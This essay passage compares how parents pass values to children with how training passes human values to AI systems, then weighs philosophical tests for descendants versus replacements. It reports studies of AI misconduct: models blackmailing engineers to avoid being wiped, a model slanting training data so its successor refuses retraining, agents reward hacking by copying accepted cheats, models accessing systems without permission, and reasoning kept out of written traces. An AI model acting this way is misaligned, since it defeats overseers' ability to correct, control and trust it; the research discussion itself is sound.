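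Children resemble their parents partly because of genes, without anyone having to teach them. A parent who is glad to see her own caution in her son may not care whether it came from genes or upbringing, but AI systems cannot inherit anything through genes. A country whose next generation were all adopted would also lose the genetic part of the resemblance. Those children would probably resemble their adoptive parents less than other children resemble theirs, but they would still grow up among the same schools, laws and neighbours.

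### Parents and everyone else

In a simple model by the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, a parent tries to pass on a trait, such as a religion, and succeeds with probability *d*, which stands for the parent's effort. If the parent fails, the child copies a random member of society, who has the parent's trait with probability *q*, the trait's share of the population. The child therefore ends up with the parent's trait with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*.

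Suppose 20% of a society belongs to a minority religion, the rest belong to the majority religion, and *d* is 0.3 for all parents. A minority child keeps the parents' religion with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and a majority child with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Majority parents seem to be nearly twice as successful, although they try no harder. If they made no effort, 80% of their children would still end up in the majority religion, so their effort adds only 6 percentage points, compared with 24 for minority parents.

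More than half of the minority's children leave, yet the minority does not shrink. Out of 100 families with one child each, 8.8 of the 20 minority children stay on average and 11.2 of the 80 majority children join them, keeping the minority at 20. The proportions stay the same whatever *d* is, even if parents have no influence at all, as long as *d* is the same for both groups. In this version of the model, the correlation between parent and child is exactly *d*, so it measures what parents add and is unrelated to how common the trait is.

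The share changes when one group tries harder. If minority parents raised *d* to 0.5 while majority parents stayed at 0.3, the minority would grow to 23.2% in one generation. Minority parents have more reason to try, because they cannot rely on neighbours to pass on their values. Dohmen and colleagues mention that Bisin and Verdier used such a model to explain, among other things, the persistence of ethnic differences in the United States.

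The Australian survey gives a rough estimate of *d*. Among students whose parents scored above average on environmentalism, about 63% also scored above average, compared with 45% of the other students. If both groups of parents were equally effective, *d* is the difference, about 0.18. That is probably too low, since sorting people into two groups ignores how strongly they feel. Still, it suggests that most of these environmentalist students would have been environmentalists even with different parents.

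The assumption that a child copies a random stranger is false, since parents have some say over whom a child meets. In the Australian data, students' friends resembled the students' parents and even grandparents in religiosity, which suggests that families live within religious communities. But the model's claim that society also influences children does have support. Dohmen and colleagues found that, after accounting for parents' attitudes, young Germans' willingness to take risks and to trust others still followed the average in their region.

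### Grandchildren and great-grandchildren

If resemblance passed only through parents, it would fade quickly. With a correlation of 0.4 between parent and child, the correlation with grandchildren would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and with great-grandchildren 0.064. If a woman were one standard deviation more devout than average, her children would on average be 0.4 standard deviations more devout. Her great-grandchildren, born about ninety years after her if generations are thirty years apart, would be almost indistinguishable from anyone else's. On these figures, having descendants would be a poor way to preserve any particular opinion, although Hanson thought that having children who have children was the main way to affect the distant future.

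Measured correlations fade more slowly than multiplication predicts. In 223 of the Australian networks, Tamariz and colleagues had answers from the student, a parent, a friend and at least one grandparent. The table compares the measured correlation between grandparent and student with the predicted one.

| | Parent and student | Grandparent and parent | Predicted for grandparent and student | Measured for grandparent and student |
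|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Environmentalism | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Politics | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Health habits | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The measured figure is also higher than the predicted one for the other four traits (music, reading, screen use and social life), though their correlations with grandparents are weak. With so few families, chance could explain some of the gaps, but all eight are in the same direction.

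Grandparents may influence grandchildren directly. The statistical analysis found signs of this for environmentalism and health habits, but no clear direct effect for religiosity or politics. About four-fifths of the link between grandparents and grandchildren ran through the parents for religiosity, and somewhat more than half for politics. Measurement error could also make the correlation between grandparents and grandchildren higher than the parent-child correlations predict. Suppose the true correlation between each generation and the next is 0.5, but careless answers reduce every measured correlation by a fifth. Researchers would measure 0.4 between each generation and the next, and predict 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) between grandparents and grandchildren. The true correlation between grandparents and grandchildren would be 0.25, so they would measure 0.20.

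Genes would have a similar effect. If genes explained 40% of the differences in some trait and nothing else made relatives alike, parent and child would correlate at 0.2, because they share half of the relevant genes. Grandparent and grandchild share a quarter, so they would correlate at 0.1 rather than 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). A lasting religious community could also keep a family's descendants similar for longer than its parents could alone. Even so, the correlation for politics is only 0.19 after two generations, and in every row of the table the students resemble their grandparents less than their parents.

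### How a society can change while families stay alike

A correlation between parents and children measures whether children of unusual parents are unusual in the same way, not whether the two generations hold the same values on average. If three mothers go to church 10, 20 and 30 times a year and their children go 0, 10 and 20 times, the correlation is a perfect 1, although average attendance has halved. In a village where everyone goes about fifty times a year, the correlation could easily be 0, because the tiny differences among the mothers need not match those among their children.

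The 1965 interviews contain real cases of both kinds. Students and parents rated eight social groups, among them Catholics, labour unions and big business, on a scale from 0 to 100. The two generations' average ratings differed by only 2.2 points, but the correlations within families ranged from just 0.12 to 0.36. Party loyalty correlated much more strongly within families, yet 36% of students called themselves independents, compared with 24% of parents. The generations differed in cynicism both within families and on average, since about three-fifths of parents were more cynical than their own child and only a fifth were less cynical.

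Religion is the trait that families pass on best, but a high correlation between parents' and children's religiousness does not guarantee that the children are as religious as their parents. *How Does Religious Value Similarity Shape Mother-Adult Child Relations Over Time* (He, Suitor and colleagues, 2025) notes that differences in religious belief between generations grew in the United States over the past decade. The most devout parents can still have the most devout children while the country becomes less religious.

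Part of the explanation may be that adults seldom change their minds permanently. Theories of cohort replacement hold that people form their opinions early and keep them, so a society changes mainly because older people die and younger people with different opinions replace them. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tested this on 183 questions from the General Social Survey, using repeated interviews with the same Americans between 2006 and 2014. Changes between interviews should tend to last if people revise their views in response to new information, and to fade if their views are settled. The results were complex but fitted settled views somewhat better. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) used a different method and more than 500 questions, and found stronger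 evidence that most answers reflect dispositions formed before adulthood.

The effect on a whole society can be large. In the earlier model country, one-sixtieth of the adults die each year. If the young are 30 percentage points more likely to accept divorce than the people who die, acceptance rises by half a point a year, or 15 points in thirty years, even if no adult changes their mind. Generational succession would then be one of the main ways a society changes its values, as well as a way of passing power to new people.

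*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), however, reports strong evidence that adults change lastingly as they grow older, though these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. That values settle early also doesn't mean parents determine them, because schools, friends, the events of the time and inherited temperament all affect people before they are adults.

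Most of these studies set out to explain differences, so it is easy to overlook what the generations have in common. In the German twin study, children hardly resembled their own parents in particular, but both generations rated benevolence high and power last. If nearly every parent in the sample had taught their children to be kind, the twin method would not have detected this influence, because the teaching would not have made one family's children different from another's. The children valued pleasure and excitement more than their parents did, but that may be because they were younger. Jennings and Niemi cite an earlier study by Robert Hess and Judith Torney, who thought that families mostly reinforce attitudes that everyone already shares and seldom give children distinctive ones.

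One way to separate the two effects is to compare real parent-child pairs with pairs of people from different families. Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,055 pairs of Chinese parents and children, according to Omnicuris' *Intergenerational value transmission*, a summary for health professionals. The real pairs were more alike, so families have some influence. But among young adults, the family's contribution was smaller for some values, such as achievement, on which their views followed the general mood of the time more closely.

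A father who says "our children share our values" may mean that his own children take after him. This is true to a modest extent, most often of religion and party and less often of general outlook, and some of the resemblance would be there even if he had taught them nothing. He may instead mean that the next generation will care about much the same things as his own, whoever raised them. This second meaning matters more for succession, since other people's children will run most of the courts and hospitals. The resemblance between generations is probably much greater than the resemblance between parent and child, though it can change a good deal within a lifetime. It is hard to tell from these surveys how much greater it is, because researchers mostly ask about things on which people disagree. Jennings and Niemi, for example, deliberately left out basic loyalty to the system of government.

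## How much human values reach AI systems

AI systems get no genes from their makers, so any human values they hold must come from training, whose stages pass on different things and fail in different ways. Developers first train a network to predict human text. They then adjust it using judgments of its answers by people or other AIs. Some also train it on a written statement of the values they want it to have. Earlier models often write the material for these later stages.

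### Learning from human text

A network that can predict the next word of a widow's letter about her husband must have learned a good deal about how people grieve. From enough text, it also learns how people argue, apologise, bargain and forgive, a broader range than any child inherits. But this is only knowledge of values, and it includes the values of swindlers and tyrants, whose letters the network must also predict. Nothing at this stage determines which values the system will act on. Anthropic has proposed a "persona selection model" to explain why AI assistants behave so much like people. According to this theory, the network learns to imitate many characters, and later training selects one of them as the assistant.

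Human text also includes writing about AI. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. In one test, the model reads in a company's emails that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and hardly covered situations in which a model acts by itself through software tools. The researchers think Claude therefore fell back on what it had learned from text and treated the test as the start of a dramatic story about an AI.

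Two results support this explanation. In a test that offered a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of invented stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour significantly, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. These models therefore probably inherited, among other things, people's fear of machines.

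### Whose values the answers resemble

Opinion surveys give a rough idea of whose values AI systems reflect. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared several models' answers to American poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models tuned on human judgments came closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and richer Americans than models that had learned only from text. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's answers with World Values Survey responses from 65 countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of −0.70.

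Developers have long since replaced those models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. But they still raise the question of whose heirs AI systems would be. A farmer in rural Pakistan, for example, could reasonably see a model with the opinions of a Californian graduate as someone else's child.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's preferences are coherent enough to count as a system of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

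They then fitted a standard statistical model of choice to the answers. It gives each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much that value fluctuates. The probability that the AI prefers *x* to *y* is then

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* is worth one unit more than *y* on average and each variance is 0.5, the AI should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better such a formula predicts choices it was not fitted to, the more coherent the preferences are.

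Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest models had circular preferences (parrot over car, car over house, house over parrot) less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option they valued most in more than 60% of cases. Larger models' preferences were also more alike. The researchers suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text.

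An AI system can have coherent values that people would not recognise as their own. The researchers estimated how each model traded different people's lives against one another by fitting a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* to the value it placed on *N* lives. They estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny favouring any country if asked directly. The curve is also odd as ethics, because going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from a thousand to ten thousand.

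Other results were more reassuring. More capable models tended to have a stronger dislike of outcomes in which AIs gained power by coercion. On 150 American policy proposals, most models clustered on the left, though a language model simulated the politicians they were compared with. All these results come from forced choices between brief descriptions, which a model might treat as a word puzzle. They are better evidence that models have patterns of preference than that a model would really sacrifice ten Americans.

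### Learning from judgments

Most assistants also learn from judgments. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the preference model) learns to predict which answer they will choose, and developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher on that model. Other AIs can do some of the judging. The assistant so learns to behave in ways its judges approve of, at least in the kinds of situation they judge.

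Approval is an imperfect guide to values, because judges can like an answer for the wrong reasons. Models trained on people's preferences tend to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses, much as a child might learn to say what pleases a teacher. Judges can also be wrong about what good behaviour is. Kutasov and colleagues used the company's own preference model to pick out examples of good conduct in situations like the blackmail test. Training on the examples it picked worked even less well than training on examples from which another AI had removed the misbehaviour. The researchers think the preference model was poor at judging what was appropriate there.

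Automatic tests often grade a model's work on programming tasks. The model can then learn reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. For example, it might write code that detects the test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning reward hacking if its training rewards it. A developer may therefore want to pass on honesty but in practice reward whatever passes the test.

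### Writing the values down

Parents rarely write out everything they hope their children will value, but Anthropic has tried to do this for its models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour in training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

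A model could learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this by training models on AI-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large, carefully made set of these texts lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% on a test the constitution does not discuss. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than its wording. The improvement persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning. In a related project, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Anthropic found that teaching a model its written specification before alignment training improved what it learned from that training.

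The researchers also compared teaching by example with teaching by giving reasons. They retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| What the training examples contained | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
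| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that also gave good reasons helped much more. Examples of the AI giving advice matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though a person rather than the AI faced the temptation in them. Similarly, a parent might teach a child more by talking through a friend's dilemma than by drilling the right answer to one question.

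The advice examples also did better on a broader behaviour audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on simulated temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on a value test because it has learned the test. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, perhaps because it had learned some of the constitution as facts about a character.

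By the end of the year, Anthropic's own researchers were less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the May experiments, in which some methods carried over well and others hardly did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models accessed real computer systems without permission during security tests. The company had deliberately switched off some safeguards for those tests. It blames its own security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, neither of which the constitution was meant to teach.

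### From one AI to another

An AI helped produce nearly every example in those experiments. For the advice data, Claude wrote the scenarios, answered them, and then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. The rate of misbehaviour after training was 19% without the rewriting and about 1% with it. People still chose which model would teach the next one, and the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to blackmail and similar behaviour.

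A teacher can also pass on things that nobody chose. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, which never mentioned cats. The second model sometimes picked up this preference anyway, and might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in several OpenAI models and also in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

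This matters because a developer who reads the training data and removes everything objectionable could still pass on an unwanted trait. But Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally failed to pass between models built on different base networks, so it would spread mainly within one family of models. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original network unchanged and adjusting a small set of added numbers. If that is right, other training methods may avoid the problem.

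A model can also slant the training documents it writes for other models. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026), a user describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would teach another model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception for changes that a model finds abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same technique worked for other beliefs. This is a single anecdote, and Claude may have copied a familiar idea about conscience. If so, a human value reached the second model through the first, against the user's wishes.

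Agents also influence one another while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions were to report a task they could not complete and not to write code just to get past the test. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

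Agents seem to have treated a cheat's acceptance partly as permission to copy it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But the record also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why so many copied cheats labelled "rejected". In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

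This influence is more like that of friends than of parents, since nobody retrained the agents. In Vaid's experiments, the cheating habit mostly disappeared when the group of agents changed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents behaved honestly on the second problem. Cheating would be more worrying if developers trained later models on the accepted work, but Vaid leaves open whether that would make the habit last.

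Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

### A long chain of good copies

Even if each generation of AI closely resembles the last, later generations may not resemble the first. Some of our ancestors hundreds of millions of years ago were fish. Each generation differed very little from its parents, so each succession could have seemed successful. Yet their human descendants now worship gods, fight over national prestige and forbid children to say certain words. AI values might change even more, because biology does not constrain them. Competition could also push a society of AIs in directions that few of its members would have chosen, even if each still cared a little about people.

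Suppose each model differs from its predecessor by one unit, always in the same direction. After sixty generations, which might take only thirty years, the latest model would be sixty units from the first, though no developer would have seen a change of more than one unit between successive models. If the changes went in random directions, they would partly cancel out, and the typical distance would be √60, or about 7.7 units.

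Unlike the fish, developers can keep old human texts, a written constitution and a fixed set of tests, and compare each new model with those instead of with its predecessor. Suppose they can remove half of any distance they find. A model that starts *d* units away and drifts by one more unit ends up (*d* + 1)/2 units away after correction, and this distance never rises above one unit, however long the chain.

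That works only for drift that the tests detect. If a fifth of each change goes unmeasured and always goes in the same direction, it adds up to twelve units after sixty generations. The standard may also move. Askell and colleagues list several Claude models as co-authors of the constitution, so one generation has already helped write the standard for the next. AI systems also produce a growing amount of the text later models will learn from.

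AIs might help find and correct the drift. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten known failings, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models, and they beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This makes it more plausible that developers could correct each generation cheaply. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these failings partly because good tests for them already existed, so the result is weak evidence about the unmeasured fifth.

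### Do human jobs require human values?

Hanson expects AIs to carry on human awe, love, law and liberty, largely because they will have to fit into roles designed for people. Carlsmith replies that fitting into the economy doesn't show shared values, and this reply looks stronger when one considers the items on Hanson's list separately. Bookkeeping, for example, doesn't require awe. A bookkeeping AI might pick up something like awe from the poetry in its training text, but the job would have done nothing to preserve it. Human bookkeepers feel awe and love at work because they are human, not because their employers require it.

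Hanson's argument should be strongest for respect for law, since employers have good reason to avoid lawless workers. Yet in Vaid's experiments with two commercial models, gpt-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5.5, one usually broke an explicit rule after seeing a cheat accepted, while the other never did. Customers evidently found uses for both. Buyers can reward honesty only to the extent that they can detect dishonesty, and they will detect very little of it with an automatic test that accepts cheating.

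The evidence on liberty supports Hanson more, since the more capable models in Mazeika and colleagues' study showed an aversion to coercive power. But even an AI that always behaved well at work might do so for reasons unlike ours. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. This is encouraging for safety, but it makes good conduct weaker evidence that AIs have inherited human values. After AI succession, there might be no one left to give instructions, and the AI's own values would matter much more.

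### Comparing AI systems with children

We can't tell from the available numbers whether AI systems take after us more than children take after their parents. Parent–child correlations depend on differences between families, and AI systems do not come from thousands of separate families. Survey comparisons instead measure how close a model's answers are to a population's, and a model could score very well by giving the most common answer every time.

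AI looks better if the comparison is with the values that a whole generation shares. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger imagined choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would. He called it "a pretty close call" and leaned towards Claude. This is one person's judgment of his employer's model, and he remains very worried about future models. Still, his judgment would be hard to explain if little of human values had reached the model.

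Experience also supports children's values in ways that training text does not. A child who decides that pain doesn't matter will soon get hurt and have reason to reconsider. Children get hungry and tired, need company, and spend nearly two decades among people who will remember how they behaved. These experiences don't make everyone good, but they rule out many strange values in every generation without anyone having to plan it. An AI system can discuss hunger without ever having been hungry. If training leaves a gap in its values, there may be nothing to fill it except the other text it was trained on.

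Parents also see their children for years, including when the children are ill, bored or unaware of being watched. Developers mostly see a model in situations they have set up, and a model that has read about a test may behave differently in it. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose main training on text had ended before the blackmail test became public, so that the models could not have known about it. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

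Developers can, however, examine a model's internal activity in a way that parents cannot examine a child's. Vaid tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by measuring activity that indicated cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission to cheat, the average was 0.49 after the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without a label. Such measurements are still crude, and the uncertainty ranges of these two averages overlap. Lindsey's team is now working on similar methods to catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal.

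## What separates a descendant from a replacement

Even a perfect match in values would not by itself make AI systems our descendants. Imagine that a plague kills everyone in a village, and strangers who have never heard of the place settle there a year later. By coincidence, they keep the same feast days, farm the same way and hold the same opinions about marriage. The dead villagers might have been glad that people like this got their houses, but the newcomers are not their descendants, because only resemblance connects the two groups. A continuity condition is a relation that successors must have to their predecessors to count as descendants rather than replacements. There are several candidates, and ordinary cases show how well each one distinguishes the two.

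### Birth, manufacture and membership

A descendant doesn't have to be genetically related to its predecessors, as adoption shows. Bayne and Kolers (2003) point out that people who adopt become parents without any genetic or gestational tie to the child, although many assume that parenthood rests in the first instance on some natural relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* notes that how far parenthood is biological or social is still debated. The answer seems clearer for a whole society, since a country full of adopted children would still have a next generation. Genetic descent isn't enough either. If a laboratory grew people from a dead nation's stored cells a thousand years later and taught them nothing about it, they would be its biological descendants but would carry on no other part of it.

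A second candidate is causal origin, but having made something is not enough to make it our descendant. If everyone in a car-making town died and the cars kept running, nobody would say that the town had left descendants. *Voluntarism and Adoption* argues similarly that causing a child to exist is not enough to create parental obligations, and that causal accounts struggle to limit the number of people responsible without being arbitrary. Setting that limit is even harder for AI, because engineers, investors, chip makers and everyone who wrote a page of the training text helped to cause the model. The paper defends a voluntarist account, in which obligations come from willingly taking on the role of parent. An AI company could take on something like that role, but most of the people whose writing went into the model have never taken on any role towards it.

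A car contains none of its makers' jokes or songs, whereas a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. So a better condition than causation is cultural origin, meaning that the successors' ways of thinking come from their predecessors. The newcomers in the plague village don't meet this condition, but meeting it isn't enough to make successors descendants. European settlers in North America learned to grow maize from the people already living there and adopted many of their names for rivers and other places. This did not make the settlers those people's descendants or make the displacement acceptable.

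Membership in a society separates descendants from replacements better than upbringing does. Upbringing explains why adopted children count as descendants, but someone who immigrates at thirty grew up elsewhere and can still become a citizen, a colleague and eventually a judge. Both the adopted child and the immigrant are members because they live under the same laws as everyone else, have obligations to particular people and claims on them in return, and hold a place that others recognise. Being present and useful is not enough. Horses did much of the work in nineteenth-century London without being members of its society, and AI systems could likewise be in every office without being members.

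Membership also depends on the society lasting long enough to admit the newcomers. Fifty people a year can move to a town of ten thousand and join it, but if a million arrive in a week, not much of the town is left to join, however friendly they are.

### Conquest and settlement

The last candidate is gradual change that the people living through it endorse at each step. Conquest is a contrasting case. In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) argues that a nation's survival is just the continuation of certain things, such as a people and a political system. The Norman Conquest of England weakened these continuities, so it may be unclear whether the same nation survived. Parfit thinks that once we know what continued and how much, there is nothing more to find out, and "the same nation" is only a way of describing it.

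After the Norman Conquest, most of the English stayed where they were under new rulers. Settlers elsewhere displaced the inhabitants as well as their rulers, and sometimes little remained except the land and a few names. The Norman Conquest resembles a handover to AI that humans survive, and displacement by settlers resembles one that ends in human extinction. The break in England eventually healed as the Normans' descendants married into the population and became English, but this took generations and was possible only because the two groups could merge.

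### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit was mainly interested in what makes someone the same person over time, and his answer helps in thinking about lines of generations. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) starts from direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having an earlier belief. Connectedness means that such connections hold, and it comes in degrees because there may be one connection or thousands. It is strong if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

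The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* illustrates the difference between continuity and strong connectedness with an example from Thomas Reid. A boy steals fruit. As an officer, he remembers the theft. As an old general, he remembers what he did as an officer but has forgotten the theft. No memory connects the general directly with the boy, but a chain of memories connects them through the officer. Continuity requires only such a chain, so it is transitive: if it holds between the boy and the officer and between the officer and the general, it holds between the boy and the general. Strong connectedness is not transitive, because a few connections can be lost at each step.

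Parfit (1971) had already compared this fading with descent. In *Personal Identity*, he imagines beings that reproduce by splitting in two. Each new being starts with its parent's memories and intentions, so a single division is about as good as survival. But memories fade, new ambitions replace old ones, and characters change. The first being may have no direct connection with one far down the line, which is then as distant from it as Parfit is from his great-great-grandson. He suggests that the first being call anyone in its line a "descendant self", even without a direct connection, and keep "future self" for those with whom it has direct connections.

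Human generations don't inherit memories, but they are directly linked by things such as a law still in force or a belief that a mother taught her daughter. If each generation keeps 90% of these things and replaces the rest at random, 0.9ⁿ of the originals survive after *n* steps, which is 81% after two steps, 48% after seven and about 10% after twenty-two. If two generations count as strongly connected when at least half of these things survive from one to the other, each generation is strongly connected with the next, so the whole line is continuous. But the first generation is not strongly connected with the eighth, which comes 210 years later if a generation lasts thirty years.

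If each generation kept 90% of its parents' ways and accepted any heirs who kept at least half of its own, every generation would accept its children, but the first would reject the eighth. Real families can change that much in fewer generations. A devout woman can live with a daughter who marries outside the church. The daughter doesn't mind when her son stops attending, and he is proud of a child who thinks religion does harm. Nobody has disowned anyone, but the woman might have fought the marriage if she had known where it would lead.

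With AI, a chain of this sort could end with no humans left. One generation lets AI systems draft its decisions, and the next, used to good drafts, lets them decide. The third generation grows up with AI companions and often prefers them to spouses, and few people in the fourth have children. Everyone might approve of their own step, and the last human might die content, but the people who took the first step would probably have called the outcome a catastrophe.

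Descendants and replacements can differ even if no single step turns one into the other. Parfit's "Combined Spectrum" shows how, using a range of imagined operations in which surgeons replace some proportion of Parfit's cells with cells that make him more like the film star Greta Garbo. The operations range from replacing nothing to destroying his brain and body and building a copy of Garbo out of new matter. Neighbouring operations differ so little that Parfit finds it hard to believe that a few extra cells could decide whether he lives or dies. He concludes that in the middle of the range, "Would this person be me?" has no answer beyond the facts about what the surgeons did, but he has no doubt that the person at the far end is someone else. Likewise, there may be a plain difference between next year's schoolchildren and a machine civilization with nothing human in it, even if there is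 no first moment at which humanity's heirs stop being its descendants.

It is unclear whether heirs need connectedness or only continuity. Parfit thought connectedness more important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Merricks, gives a reason to value continuity too. People often change their characters on purpose, and this doesn't seem to weaken their reason to care about their own future. Similarly, a country that abolishes slavery deliberately cuts some of its connections with its past, but this hardly makes its later citizens worse heirs. Yet if continuity were all that mattered, nobody could object to the chain that ends with the last contented human. It seems better to give some weight to an unbroken chain and more to direct connections.

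Parfit also warned against treating selves and generations as interchangeable. Perhaps we inherit our parents' commitments, as a later self might inherit those of an earlier one, but it may make no sense to say that we deserve punishment for our parents' crimes. He argued that two relations can have the same form without being morally equivalent, because their content may differ. So even if each AI model follows smoothly from the last, that doesn't give the line of models the moral standing of a human family.

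### Improvement that each generation endorses

Some opponents of successionism prefer their own kind, much as people prefer their own relatives to cleverer and kinder strangers, though they don't claim that only flesh and blood can have value. They would never agree to sterilise their relatives to make room for the strangers. But they could welcome very large changes in humanity if the changes were gradual, each generation came from the last and endorsed them, and nothing replaced anyone at any particular moment. Their model is the slow evolution of apes into humans. They contrast this with a scenario in which apes raise another species for meat, and the animals become cleverer and morally better than their keepers, peacefully sterilise them, and take over the planet.

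These two cases differ in more than kinship. The livestock are a separate line, but they also forcibly sterilise apes who presumably want young. If the apes had freely decided to have no more young and leave everything to the livestock, some people would no longer object, though anyone who cares about the apes' line continuing still would. The contrast therefore mixes an objection about kinship with one about force, and only the first would still apply to a voluntary AI succession.

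Evolution is also a strange model of endorsement, since no ape ever considered where its species was heading. At most, each mother accepted an infant that was very like herself. Counting that as endorsement would make endorsing a change little more than raising one's young, but if endorsement requires reflection, our ancestors never endorsed the changes that produced us.

Even reflective endorsement normally covers only the next step. Each parent in the devout woman's family approved of their own child, but nobody approved of the total change across the generations. Requiring the first generation to approve of the final result would be too strict, because it would rule out most of human history. It is more reasonable to ask each generation to consider where a trend is going as well as what comes next. Apes could not do this, but people deciding how much to leave to AI can. Their approval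 would count for less, though, if they gave it mainly because AI systems had brought them up to do so.

### Does speed matter in itself?

Many people who would accept a slow change would reject the same change if it came quickly. They may dislike speed itself, or the lack of time to endorse or object. Slowness without endorsement seems to count for little. Settlers took centuries to displace the peoples of North America, but that did not make it acceptable. A quick change can be fine if people choose it. A woman who emigrates may change her language, job and friends within a month, and people still regard her as the same person.

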